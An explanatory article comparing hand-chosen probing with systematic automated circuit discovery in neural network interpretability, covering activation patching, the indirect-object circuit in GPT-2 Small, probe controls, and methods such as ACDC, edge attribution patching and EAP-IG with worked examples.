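# Systematic Discovery versus Hand-Chosen Probing of the Internal Parts of Neural Networks

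## Components, interventions and the choices a researcher makes

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that tries to explain how a neural network's internal parts compute its outputs. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the network performs well. Because nobody designs the parts for a purpose, researchers have to study them after training to learn how the network works.

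In a hand-chosen study, a researcher selects certain parts, concepts or behaviours in advance, usually because of a hunch about what they do, and runs experiments on those. In a systematic search, a procedure applies the same test to every part or connection on a declared list, called the candidate pool. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) draws a related distinction between reverse engineering, in which researchers split a network into components and then try to work out what each one does, and concept-based work, in which they start from a human concept and look for components that match it. The two distinctions overlap only partly, since a researcher can reverse-engineer three components picked on intuition, or look for one concept in every layer of a model.

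### The parts of a transformer

Most of the evidence on the question comes from transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer reads text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, the logit, for how likely it is to come next. One example, from the interpretability benchmark *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), is the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". The natural next word is "Mary", the indirect object. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) introduced this task and studied it in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model that is tiny by current standards. It scored the model by the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Across 100,000 such sentences, the average difference was 3.56, and the right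 name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. For a single sentence, a difference of 3.56 means the model gives "Mary" about 35 times the probability of "John".

Inside the model, each token has a vector, a running list of numbers called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the sum of the token's initial vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. The stream does no processing itself. A component "reads" from the stream when it takes the vector as input, and "writes" to it when it adds its output to the vector.

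Two kinds of component write to the stream. An attention head moves information between tokens. For example, a head can move information from the position of "Mary" into the stream at the final word "to". An MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron) transforms the vector at each token separately. GPT-2 Small has 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks, with 12 heads and one block in each of its 12 layers. Elhage and colleagues show that the heads in a layer run in parallel and that each adds its own term to the stream, which makes a single head a convenient unit of study. However, the heads' effects on the final answer do not necessarily add up, because the later layers are not linear.

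Since the stream is a running sum, a component in layer 9 can read whatever a component in layer 2 wrote, and this connection is called an edge. A head reads the stream through three channels. The query and key determine which tokens it attends to, and the value determines what it copies from them. Many researchers therefore draw three edges from an earlier component to a later head. A circuit is a small set of components and edges that, according to some researcher or algorithm, carries out a particular behaviour.

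### Probing and patching

The oldest tool for studying a network's internals is the probe, a simple classifier that a researcher trains to read a chosen concept from the network's activations (the values its components produce on a given input). For the example sentence, the concept might be "which of the two names occurs twice". The researcher runs the model on a few thousand similar sentences, stores the residual stream at the last token after some layer, labels each stored vector with the right answer, and fits a weighted sum of the vector's entries to predict the label. If the classifier does well on new sentences, the information is present in an easily readable form at that point in the model. This doesn't show that the model uses the information, and Sharkey and colleagues list among the method's open problems that probes detect correlations rather than causes. A probe also finds only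 the concept that the researcher chose to label.

To find causes, researchers intervene. The standard intervention is activation patching, which Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, break down into three runs of the model:

1. A clean run on the original prompt, with all activations saved. Here the prompt is the example sentence, and the model answers "Mary".
2. A corrupted run on an altered prompt, again with activations saved. If the second half becomes "Mary gave an apple to", the right answer becomes "John".
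3. A patched run, in which the researcher overwrites the activation of one component with its value from the other run and lets everything after it recompute.

The patched run can go in either direction. In noising, the researcher runs the clean prompt and inserts a corrupted activation, to see what breaks the behaviour. In denoising, the researcher runs the corrupted prompt and inserts a clean activation, to see what restores it. Both quantities have names from the statistics of causal mediation. Write *a* for the clean prompt, *a′* for the corrupted one, and Y(*a*, M(*a′*)) for the logit difference on prompt *a* when component M has the value it takes on prompt *a′*. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, then define:

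Natural indirect effect (removing M): NIE = Y(*a*, M(*a*)) − Y(*a*, M(*a′*))

Pure indirect effect (restoring M): PIE = Y(*a′*, M(*a*)) − Y(*a′*, M(*a′*))

Suppose that the logit difference, the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John", is 4.0 on the clean prompt and −4.0 on the corrupted one. Inserting a head's corrupted activation into the clean run lowers the logit difference to 3.0, so the head's NIE is 1.0. Inserting the same head's clean activation into the corrupted run raises it only to −3.6, so the head's PIE is 0.4. The 0.6 gap between the two effects is interaction, the part of the head's effect that depends on the activations in the rest of the model.

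Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that Judea Pearl's original definition of the natural indirect effect is what the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele calls the pure indirect effect. Readers therefore have to check which formula the name refers to.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use two toy circuits to show why corrupting components in a clean run and restoring them in a corrupted run can give different results. In the first circuit, component C produces the right answer only if A and B both work. Corrupting either one breaks the behaviour, but restoring just one does not recover it, so a researcher who only restores components one at a time will miss both. In the second circuit, C needs only one of the two. Corrupting A alone does no harm because B still works, but restoring A alone is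 enough to recover the behaviour. A researcher who only corrupts components one at a time will therefore miss both A and B.

The result also depends on how the two prompts differ, because a component that treats both prompts alike has no effect when patched. Heimersheim and Nanda go through several ways of corrupting a sentence of this kind. Applied to the running example, four of them look like this:

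| Change to the sentence | Names, in order | What patching can locate |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the giver | Mary, John … Mary | The identity and position of the indirect object |
| New names, same pattern | Alice, Bob … Bob | Where the model represents the names themselves |
| Bring in a third person as giver | Mary, John … Alice | Components that depend on a name occurring twice |
| Three new, different names | Alice, Bob … Charlie | All the components relevant to the task |

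None of the four would reveal a component whose only job is to register that the sentence is in English.

Patching with a value from another prompt is one form of ablation, the general term for removing a component's contribution. The simplest form sets the activation to zero. Wang and colleagues found that this gave noisy results, probably, they thought, because zero is an arbitrary value and later components may rely on the average activation as a fixed offset. They instead used the average over a set of reference sentences, which erases what varies between sentences (the particular name) and keeps what is constant. Other researchers object to both zeros and averages because the model may never produce such activations by itself, so they prefer values from a real second prompt.

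All of these interventions act on a whole component, so the change reaches every later component. To test a single edge, a researcher uses path patching, which sends the altered value to only one chosen receiver and the original value to the others.

### How much of the behaviour a circuit accounts for

Once somebody proposes a circuit C, the usual check is to ablate everything outside it and see how much of the behaviour remains. This is its faithfulness. With *m* for the metric (here the logit difference), G for the full model and "empty" for the model with every component ablated, the common definition, which Mueller and colleagues also adopt, is:

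faithfulness = (*m*(C) − *m*(empty)) / (*m*(G) − *m*(empty))

If the full model scores 4.0, the fully ablated model 0.5 and the circuit 3.3, faithfulness is (3.3 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 2.8 / 3.5 = 0.8. The circuit recovers 80% of what the full model adds over the fully ablated model. Wang and colleagues instead reported the difference between the model's score and the circuit's, which would be 0.7 here and is ideally zero.

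The ratio can exceed 1 because some heads push against the right answer, as *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) notes, and a circuit that leaves them out can beat the full model. With the figures above, a circuit scoring 4.7 would have a faithfulness of 1.2. One circuit in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reached 3.48. Whether a score above 1 counts as a success depends on the aim. Mueller and colleagues note that researchers use faithfulness both to find the parts that help performance and to find all the parts that matter, helpful or harmful. They propose a separate measure for each purpose. Under the second measure, outperforming the full model counts as an error.

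High faithfulness also does not show that the circuit is necessary, since other components might do the same job. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) therefore adds a test it calls completeness, which ablates the circuit, keeps the rest of the model, and computes the same ratio. An ideal circuit scores 1 on faithfulness and 0 on completeness.

### The size of the search

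In a model with 144 heads, a researcher can test each one. Testing every pair takes 10,296 experiments, and testing every triple takes 487,344. There are 2 to the power 144 possible sets of heads, a number with 44 digits, which is too many to test.

A model has more edges than heads, and the number of edges depends on how the researcher defines the graph. The usual figure for GPT-2 Small is about 32,000, from *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* by Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023). *Circuit Condensation* (2026) uses a coarser graph of the same model with 2,041 edges. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) treats each component as a separate unit at every token position, and counts an average of roughly 593,000 edges for one version of the Mary-and-John task and 25.7 million in Llama-3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights.

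Exact patching takes about one run of the model per edge and prompt. Testing 32,000 edges on 100 prompts therefore takes about 3.2 million runs, and a model with that many edges is far smaller than any in commercial use today. Much of the work on systematic search therefore develops approximations that avoid running every test in full.

### Five choices

Before any result comes out, the researcher has settled five things, sometimes without noticing.

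1. **The units.** These may be whole layers, heads, MLP blocks, single neurons, or features that another model has learned to extract. The architecture offers ready-made units, but Sharkey and colleagues warn that single neurons and heads often respond to several unrelated things, so the network's own division of labour may run along other lines.
2. **The behaviour.** Wang and colleagues say openly that they picked their task because it is linguistically meaningful and because an algorithm a person can understand solves it. Conmy and colleagues report that most researchers pick clearly defined behaviours, since a vague one would give a mixture of circuits that is hard to interpret.
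3. **The inputs.** These are the prompts and their corrupted counterparts. Mueller and colleagues hold that the corrupted prompt to a large extent defines the task: if it replaces a name with a random one, the experiment is about choosing the right name over a random name, which is not the same as producing the right name.
4. **The test.** This covers the metric, the ablation and the cut-off for calling a component important. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) lists six separate decisions within the ablation alone, among them the replacement value, the token positions, and whether to ablate the circuit or everything around it. According to *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), changing the metric or the way of corrupting the prompt can change what the experimenter concludes.
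5. **The report.** The researcher decides which results to publish, which components to describe in words, and whether readers get to see the scores of the rest.

The choices also affect one another, since the corrupted prompt can change how much it matters whether a researcher removes components or restores them. In GPT-2 Small, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues ranked all heads on the Mary-and-John task by the effect of removing them and again by the effect of restoring them. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.92 when the corrupted prompt swapped the two names, but only 0.51 when it contained three unrelated names.

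In a hand-chosen study, the researcher makes all five choices. The first includes both what kind of unit to study and which individual units to test. The researcher can also change these choices during the study. After a surprising result on one head, for example, the researcher can try a new set of sentences or design a test for that head alone.

A systematic search tests every unit in a pool the researcher has declared, whether or not anyone expected it to matter, so the researcher no longer selects individual units. The researcher still chooses the behaviour and the inputs. The researcher also chooses the kind of unit, except in methods that learn the units from the model, where the researcher chooses the learning procedure instead. Conmy and colleagues describe circuit research as three steps (choose a behaviour with its dataset and metric, choose the level of detail, patch until only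 the relevant parts remain) and claim to automate the third. The researcher still designs the test, but has to fix it before the run and cannot adapt it to a favourite candidate. The search scores every candidate, so a full report is possible, but someone still decides whether to publish it and which high scorers to explain.

Many studies fall between systematic discovery and hand-chosen probing. Wang and colleagues, for instance, tested every attention head but left MLP blocks out of their main experiments, so their search was systematic within a type of component they had chosen by hand.

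### What "unbiased" means

Advocates of systematic search sometimes call it unbiased, a word that is easy to misunderstand. In screening experiments, such as testing a library of chemical compounds to find a drug, it means that every compound in the library goes through the same assay, whatever the chemists expect of it. Compounds outside the library go untested, and the assay may be poor. A search of a neural network is unbiased in this sense if every component or edge in the declared pool gets the same test. A search that tests all 144 attention heads in GPT-2 Small the same way is therefore unbiased, even though it can't find anything in an MLP block.

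In statistics, an estimator (a rule for calculating a quantity from data) is unbiased if its average over repeated samples equals the true value. A screen that is unbiased in the sense of treating every candidate alike can still give biased estimates. Attribution patching, for example, treats every edge alike, but it replaces each edge's exact effect with a straight-line approximation, which takes only a few runs for the whole model. That approximation can be systematically off, and using more prompts will not correct it. Conversely, a researcher who tests one favourite head on a random sample of sentences gets an unbiased estimate of that head's average effect on such sentences, even though the choice of head was biased.

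A search that tests every edge the same way can still pick out some by chance. If none of 32,000 edges had any effect, and the test wrongly flagged 1% of such edges, the search would return about 320 of them.

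## The case for choosing components by hand

Supporters of hand-chosen work argue that a researcher with a specific idea about a model needs fewer experiments to test it, and can learn what a component does as well as whether it matters. Wang and colleagues' study of how GPT-2 Small performs the Mary-and-John task is a prominent example. In *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, Nanda counted the circuit they found as perhaps the third well-understood circuit in a real model. GPT-2 Small is now a historical model, but researchers still use the task as a testbed, as in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026).

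### Tracing the circuit back from the answer

A short algorithm solves the task: find all the names in the sentence, drop any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues looked for the heads that carry out these steps. They worked backwards from the model's output, asking in each round which heads fed the ones they had just found.

They used path patching, here from one head (the sender) to one chosen receiver. The altered sentence replaces the names with three unrelated ones. The procedure runs as follows:

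1. Run the model on the original and the altered sentence, and save all activations.
2. Run the original sentence again, with the sender set to its altered value and every other head held at its original value. The MLP blocks recompute. Save what the receiver would now get as input.
3. Run the original sentence once more, overwrite only the receiver's input with the saved value, let everything after it recompute, and measure the logit difference.

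Holding the other heads fixed blocks any route that passes through a third head. The researchers averaged each result over more than 200 sentence pairs.

In the first round, the receiver was the model's final output. Patching three heads in layers 9 and 10 greatly reduced the logit difference, and patching two others greatly increased it. The first three attended mostly to "Mary", so the researchers guessed that they copy whatever name they attend to. To test this, they calculated what each head would write if it attended to only one name. That name was among the top five predicted tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They called the three heads Name Movers.

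The researchers next asked why the Name Movers attend to "Mary" and not to "John". Using path patching, they found four heads in layers 7 and 8 that affect the Name Movers' queries. When they patched all four, the Name Movers attended more to the first "John", so these heads reduce the Name Movers' attention to the repeated name.

Their input in turn had to include the information that "John" occurs twice. In a third round, the researchers found heads that attend from the second "John" back to the first, and others that attend to the token just after the first. The latter pattern matched that of induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence and were already known from the work of Elhage and colleagues. Induction heads depend on heads that attend to the previous token, so the researchers looked for those too and found two.

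Finally, they ablated all three Name Movers at once to see whether they had missed any. The logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over, and they added eight of these backup heads to the circuit. The complete circuit has 26 heads:

| Group | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | 2 | Mark each token with the one before it |
| Duplicate Token | 3 | Detect that a name has occurred before |
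| Induction | 4 | Detect the same thing by another route |
| S-Inhibition (S for subject) | 4 | Steer the Name Movers away from the repeated name |
| Name Mover | 3 | Copy the remaining name to the output |
| Negative Name Mover | 2 | Push against the name they attend to |
| Backup Name Mover | 8 | Copy names when the Name Movers are gone |

Each round tested heads systematically, but the researchers chose by hand which receiver to examine next, which of its channels to patch, and how to test the role of whatever they found.

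### Three tests of the circuit

Wang and colleagues then checked the circuit against three criteria. They write F for the average logit difference, M for the full model and C for the circuit.

The gap between F(M) and F(C), their measure of faithfulness, was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's 3.56.

Completeness asks whether the circuit leaves anything out. If it doesn't, then removing the same heads from the circuit and from the model should hurt both equally. For every subset K of the circuit, the following quantity should therefore be small:

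incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

The completeness test described earlier, which ablates the whole circuit, is the special case where K equals C. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so the researchers tested only a sample. Random subsets and whole groups of heads gave small scores. A greedy search, which added heads to K one by one to make the score as bad as possible, found subsets with scores up to 3.09, nearly as large as the model's entire logit difference. These subsets mixed heads from several groups, and the researchers could not interpret them.

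Minimality means that every head in the circuit is needed. To test each head, the researchers looked for a set of other heads whose removal makes that head's contribution visible. For instance, with the other three S-Inhibition heads removed, removing head 8.10 (layer 8, head 10) lowered the score from 1.01 to 0.24. Every head changed the score by at least 1% of the original logit difference, although some of the backup heads barely exceeded that.

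The researchers also built a simpler circuit of 13 heads, without the backup and negative heads. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, smaller than that of the full circuit. Tests on random subsets and whole groups of heads showed that it was incomplete, but the two circuits did about equally badly under the greedy search. The evidence therefore supports the roles of the main groups better than it supports the claim that these 26 heads are the whole mechanism. The circuit also leaves the MLP blocks unexplained, and ablating all of them after the first layer makes the model rate the wrong name as more likely than the right one.

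### Probes and their controls

Where Wang and colleagues started from a behaviour, a researcher who trains a probe starts from a concept. The standard linear probe is:

P(label | *h*) = softmax(A*h* + *b*)

Here *h* is the activation vector, A is a matrix with one row per label, and *b* holds one constant per label. A*h* + *b* gives each label a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. With two labels and scores of 2 and 0, the probabilities are 88% and 12%. Training adjusts A and *b* to make the correct labels as probable as possible, and leaves the model itself unchanged.

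High accuracy may come from the probe's own ability to learn rather than from the model. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag and kept it fixed, so that "dog" might get tag 17 in every sentence. A probe can learn these tags only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real tags minus the accuracy on the random ones. On ELMo, a language model from 2018, they found:

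| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the large MLP memorises random tags nearly as well, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo.

Selectivity has its own critics. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task rewards pure memorisation and does not resemble language, because it gives a word such as "love" the same tag everywhere, even though the word can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that selectivity would rank as the worst of those tested, although the paper's other experiments suggested otherwise.

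Researchers still use such controls and adapt them to the question. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether patching in a given hidden state will succeed. Since success also depends on the state's position in the chain of thought, the control shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes outperform this control, so position alone is unlikely to explain their performance.

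### Information that the model does not use

A probe can pass these controls and still find something that plays no part in the model's behaviour. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. Yet a probe recovered tense from one of the models with 82.8% accuracy, against 82.9% when the training data contained mixed tenses and 50% by chance. Much of this accuracy came from pretrained word vectors. With word vectors trained from scratch, it fell to about 63%, still above chance. The researchers conclude that a probe's failure can be more informative than its success.

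Researchers usually respond by adding a causal test. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) removed a property from the activations of BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context, and measured how much its predictions worsened. They trained a linear probe for the property, deleted the directions it used, and repeated this until no new linear probe did meaningfully better than always guessing the most common label. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions. Before any deletion, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly.

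| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Word prediction without the property (%) | Word prediction without random directions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (coarse) | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

BERT evidently relies on part of speech, but deleting information about phrase boundaries did not harm its performance, even though a probe could easily detect them. Across six properties, Elazar and colleagues found no significant correlation between how accurately a probe detected a property and how much deleting it harmed performance, though six data points are few for such a test.

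The results also depend on the setting. In the experiment above, BERT was given the word it had to predict. When the word was hidden, deleting information about where phrases end lowered its accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, while deleting random directions lowered it by 0.4. A causal test shows whether the model uses a property under the conditions of the test, which may not be the conditions the researcher cares about.

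### Prior knowledge saves experiments

Wang and colleagues saved work by reasoning about what each head could be doing. For example, they patched only the queries of the Name Movers, because they had already seen that these heads copy names through their values, and they argued that "Mary" comes too early in the sentence for its key to carry much information about the task. They describe eight sweeps. With 144 heads, that makes at most 1,152 sender-receiver tests, compared with about 32,000 edges in the usual graph of the model.

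Skipping tests saves effort, but nobody learns what those tests would have found. Prior knowledge can also lead researchers to the right component but give them the wrong idea of what it does. For example, the induction heads were where the researchers expected them, but they passed on the position of the first "John" instead of continuing a repeated sequence.

Circuits found by hand also gave later researchers a benchmark. In *Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Atkinson and Prakash (2024) describe how developers judged early automated methods by whether they recovered these circuits.

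### Fewer tests, more statistical power

Because a large search flags some components by chance, a researcher who runs many tests needs stronger evidence from each. The simplest rule is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of even one false alarm below 5%, a result must reach p < 0.0025 with 20 tests and p < 0.0000016 with 32,000.

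A stricter threshold makes real effects easier to miss. Suppose a component's true effect is four times the standard error, the typical size of the random error in its estimate. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the effect passes the threshold for 20 tests 84% of the time, but it passes the threshold for 32,000 tests only 21% of the time.

However, more data can make up for this. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of prompts, so roughly doubling the prompts brings the larger search back to 84%. The search then takes far more computing time, since it tests 1,600 times as many candidates on twice as many prompts. The argument from power is therefore strongest where prompts are scarce or each run takes a lot of computing time.

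Correcting for multiple tests often changes little when the set of planned tests is small. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) reports 18 causal tests, using three methods on each of six models. Fourteen remain significant after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, a milder rule that limits the expected share of false alarms among the positive results.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows what can happen without a correction for multiple tests. It correlates many directions in the activations of a BERT model with the sentiment of 300 film-review sentences. The model's weights are random, so it can't have learned anything about sentiment, yet several correlations are significant at the 5% level. A correction would remove them. But a simple probe trained on the random model also beats chance, and testing only one hand-chosen concept doesn't prevent this. The researcher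 has to run the same probe on a randomised network for comparison.

When researchers report a small number of tests, that number must also include any informal ones. A researcher who looks informally at 50 attention heads and then reports tests on three has run more than three tests. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) warns that estimates from a fixed sample can mislead when researchers scan many candidates and refine their hypotheses as they go, and it proposes statistics that remain valid when they work this way.

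### What a component does

Patching shows that changing a component changes the output. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) call this causal relevance in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* and distinguish it from causal role, the operation the component performs. Different roles can produce the same effect. *The Same But Different* (2024), which relies on path patching, likewise notes that the method on its own only identifies important heads.

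Hu and colleagues take an example from neuroscience. When researchers suddenly silence a certain song region in a zebra finch's brain, the bird's singing breaks down, but if they destroy the region permanently, the bird recovers. Sudden silencing disrupts other regions downstream, so its effect does not isolate what the silenced region itself does.

Proponents of choosing components by hand argue that to establish a component's role, researchers should state the operation they think it performs and use that hypothesis to predict where and when an effect should appear, which later quantities should change, and which should not.

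Wang and colleagues did this for the S-Inhibition heads. Those heads might tell the Name Movers which name to avoid ("John") or which position to avoid. Simply removing them can't separate the two accounts, because it removes both kinds of information. The researchers therefore built sentences that changed one and kept the other, and patched the heads' outputs from those sentences into the original run:

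| Information patched in | Logit difference |
|---|---|
| Original name and position | 3.55 |
| Random name, original position | 2.45 |
| Original name, reversed position | −0.99 |
| Reversed name and position | −3.16 |

Reversing the position and substituting a random name each had an effect, so the heads passed on both the position and the name. Changing the position had the larger effect. A score for the heads' overall importance would not have shown this.

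The argument shows that somebody has to propose a role, but not that a person must pick the component, since a researcher can also form hypotheses about components that a search has found. The hypothesis may not even have to come from a person. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) instructs an AI agent to propose what a given component computes, on which tokens, and what it contributes downstream.

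Hu and colleagues also want researchers to treat the choice of unit as a hypothesis, which many hand-chosen studies do not do. Someone who studies attention heads and gets good results may conclude that the model is organised by heads, when the same computation might be clearer in single neurons or in patterns across many of them. In the prefrontal cortex, for example, scientists can still decode information about a task after excluding every neuron that responds selectively to it. Hu and colleagues recommend checking neighbouring levels, such as whether the information can still be decoded from the wider population when a selective unit is left out, but they do not ask researchers to search every possible level.

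### Predictions that can fail

A researcher who knows what a component is supposed to do can predict how the model will behave on new inputs. If the model finds the answer by dropping the repeated name, a prompt that repeats both names should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the two halves of the example. The model then gave the wrong name a higher probability 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence was about John instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so adding a sentence was not enough to cause the errors. They concede that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit, and that they do not fully understand what the heads do on them. The result is better evidence that the model detects duplicates than that the particular 26 heads are the ones responsible.

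A prediction is a stricter test if the researcher also decides in advance what would count as failure. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) sets numerical thresholds before the analysis so that nobody can quietly replace a failed claim with a weaker one. It credits three of its most useful results to failures that these thresholds exposed. Wang and colleagues did not always set such strict criteria. They describe their 2% cut-off for including backup heads as arbitrary, though they also published the completeness scores that count against their circuit.

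Passing a test does not rule out other explanations. *Position* (2026) criticises Wang and colleagues for not stating the assumptions under which their patching results identify the true circuit, and argues that measures such as faithfulness cannot replace those assumptions. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) asks for a stable unit, predictable effects of intervention and clear criteria for failure, and judges that many current mechanistic claims do not meet these requirements.

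A systematic search can also use a threshold fixed in advance. But its ranked list of edges gives researchers no reason to expect trouble from a sentence that mentions Mary twice until someone works out what the edges do.

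## The case for testing every connection automatically

A researcher tracing a circuit by hand has to decide at each step which component to examine. Conmy and colleagues call this manual inspection a major obstacle to studying larger models and more complicated behaviours. Automatic search replaces these decisions with a single rule applied to every edge. Its supporters argue that this saves researchers time and tests important edges even if nobody has a theory about them.

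The best-known early automatic method reduced researchers' labour but increased computation, because an exact search through all of GPT-2 Small's edges would take far more tests than Wang and colleagues needed to trace their circuit by hand. Later methods reduced both labour and computation by estimating the effect of each edge instead of measuring it.

### ACDC: removing edges one by one

Conmy and colleagues named their algorithm ACDC, for Automatic Circuit Discovery. The researcher supplies a set of prompts, a corrupted version of each, and a threshold τ. ACDC then starts from the full graph and removes edges:

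1. Sort the components from the output back to the input, and begin at the output.
2. Take one edge into the current component and replace what it carries with its value on the corrupted prompt. All edges removed earlier stay corrupted.
3. Measure how far the model's output now is from that of the full model.
4. If the distance has grown by less than τ, remove the edge for good. Otherwise restore it.
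5. Repeat this for the component's other incoming edges, then move back to the next component.

The remaining edges are the circuit. The distance is usually the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. With *p* for the full model's probabilities and *q* for those of the reduced model, it is:

D = Σ *p* log(*p* / *q*)

Suppose the full model gives "Mary" 80% and "John" 20%, and the threshold τ is 0.05. Corrupting one edge changes the probabilities to 70% and 30%. The divergence rises from 0 to 0.026, which is less than τ, so ACDC removes the edge. Corrupting a second edge as well changes the probabilities to 60% and 40%, and the divergence rises to 0.092. This increase of 0.066 is above τ, so ACDC keeps the second edge.

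ACDC tests each edge after removing others, so the order of the tests can affect the result. Conmy and colleagues report one case in which it did.

They tested the algorithm, ACDC, on behaviours that people had already explained. In the Greater-Than task, the model reads a sentence such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" and should continue with a two-digit number above 17. Hanna, Liu and Variengien had earlier traced this behaviour in GPT-2 Small by hand, and found early components that respond to the "17" and late MLP blocks that raise the scores of later years. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, or 0.2%. The earlier study had found all 68, and ACDC recovered all five types of component in the hand-traced circuit.

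ACDC was worse at finding components that work against the right answer, such as the Negative Name Movers in the Mary-and-John circuit. If the metric is the logit difference, corrupting such a head improves the score, so a rule that keeps only edges whose removal lowers the score will drop it. KL divergence detects changes in either direction, but ACDC still recovered these heads only at very small thresholds. Conmy and colleagues note that methods that optimise a single metric systematically miss such components.

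### Estimating every edge at once

ACDC runs the model separately for every edge it tests. According to *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024), ACDC can't handle models with billions of weights or more than a few hundred examples.

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, avoid the separate runs with a method called edge attribution patching (EAP). Write *e* for the vector an edge carries on the clean prompt, *e′* for the vector it carries on the corrupted prompt, and L for the logit difference as a function of that vector. A Taylor expansion around the clean value gives:

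L(*e′*) = L(*e*) + (*e′* − *e*) · ∇L(*e*) + higher-order terms

Here ∇L(*e*) is the gradient, which lists how fast the logit difference changes with each entry of the vector. Dropping the higher-order terms leaves a straight-line estimate of what patching the edge would do:

attribution score = (*e′* − *e*) · ∇L(*e*)

Suppose an edge carries (2, 1) on the clean prompt and (0.5, 1.5) on the corrupted one, and the gradient is (0.8, −0.4). The change in activation is (−1.5, 0.5). The score is −1.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × (−0.4) = −1.4, so EAP predicts that patching this edge would lower the logit difference by 1.4.

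A single backward pass, the calculation that training uses to adjust the weights, gives the gradients for all edges at once. Each pair of prompts therefore takes two forward passes and one backward pass, however many edges the model has. EAP averages the scores over the prompt pairs, ranks the edges by absolute score, and keeps as many of the top edges as the researcher wants.

The estimate fails where the logit difference is flat. Suppose an edge carries a single number, 4 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. As this number increases from 0 to 2, the logit difference rises by the same amount, and beyond 2 it stays level. Patching in the corrupted value therefore lowers the logit difference by 2. But at 4 a small change has no effect, so the gradient is 0 and the score is (0 − 4) × 0 = 0. EAP would rank this edge among the least important in the model.

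Less extreme curves also distort the scores. Syed and colleagues compared EAP with exact patching on a small model that completes descriptions of Python functions. The two sets of scores agreed only weakly (R² = 0.27, where 1 is a perfect linear fit), and EAP made effects look about twice as large as they were. Even so, EAP matched hand-found circuits better than ACDC did on two of three tasks. They recommend running EAP first and then ACDC on the remaining edges, which improved the results on the Python task.

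### Averaging the gradient along a path

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, address the problem of flat gradients with integrated gradients, a technique that other researchers had developed to find which parts of an input matter to a prediction. Their method, EAP-IG, blends the clean and corrupted prompts in *m* steps, runs the model on each blend, and averages the gradients:

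score = (*e′* − *e*) · (1/*m*) Σ ∇L(blend *k*/*m*), for *k* = 1 to *m*

The blending happens in the vectors that represent the input tokens, since there is no sentence halfway between two sentences.

In the example with the flat gradient, suppose the edge's value rises evenly from 0 to 4 as the blend moves from the corrupted prompt to the clean one. With five steps, the values are 0.8, 1.6, 2.4, 3.2 and 4. The gradient is 1 at the first two and 0 at the other three, so the average is 0.4 and the score is −4 × 0.4 = −1.6. The exact effect is −2, and more steps would bring the estimate closer.

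Five steps were enough in practice, so EAP-IG takes about five times as much compute as EAP. It also works with KL divergence as the metric, which EAP cannot use because the unpatched model's divergence from itself on the clean prompt is 0, its minimum, so every gradient there is 0.

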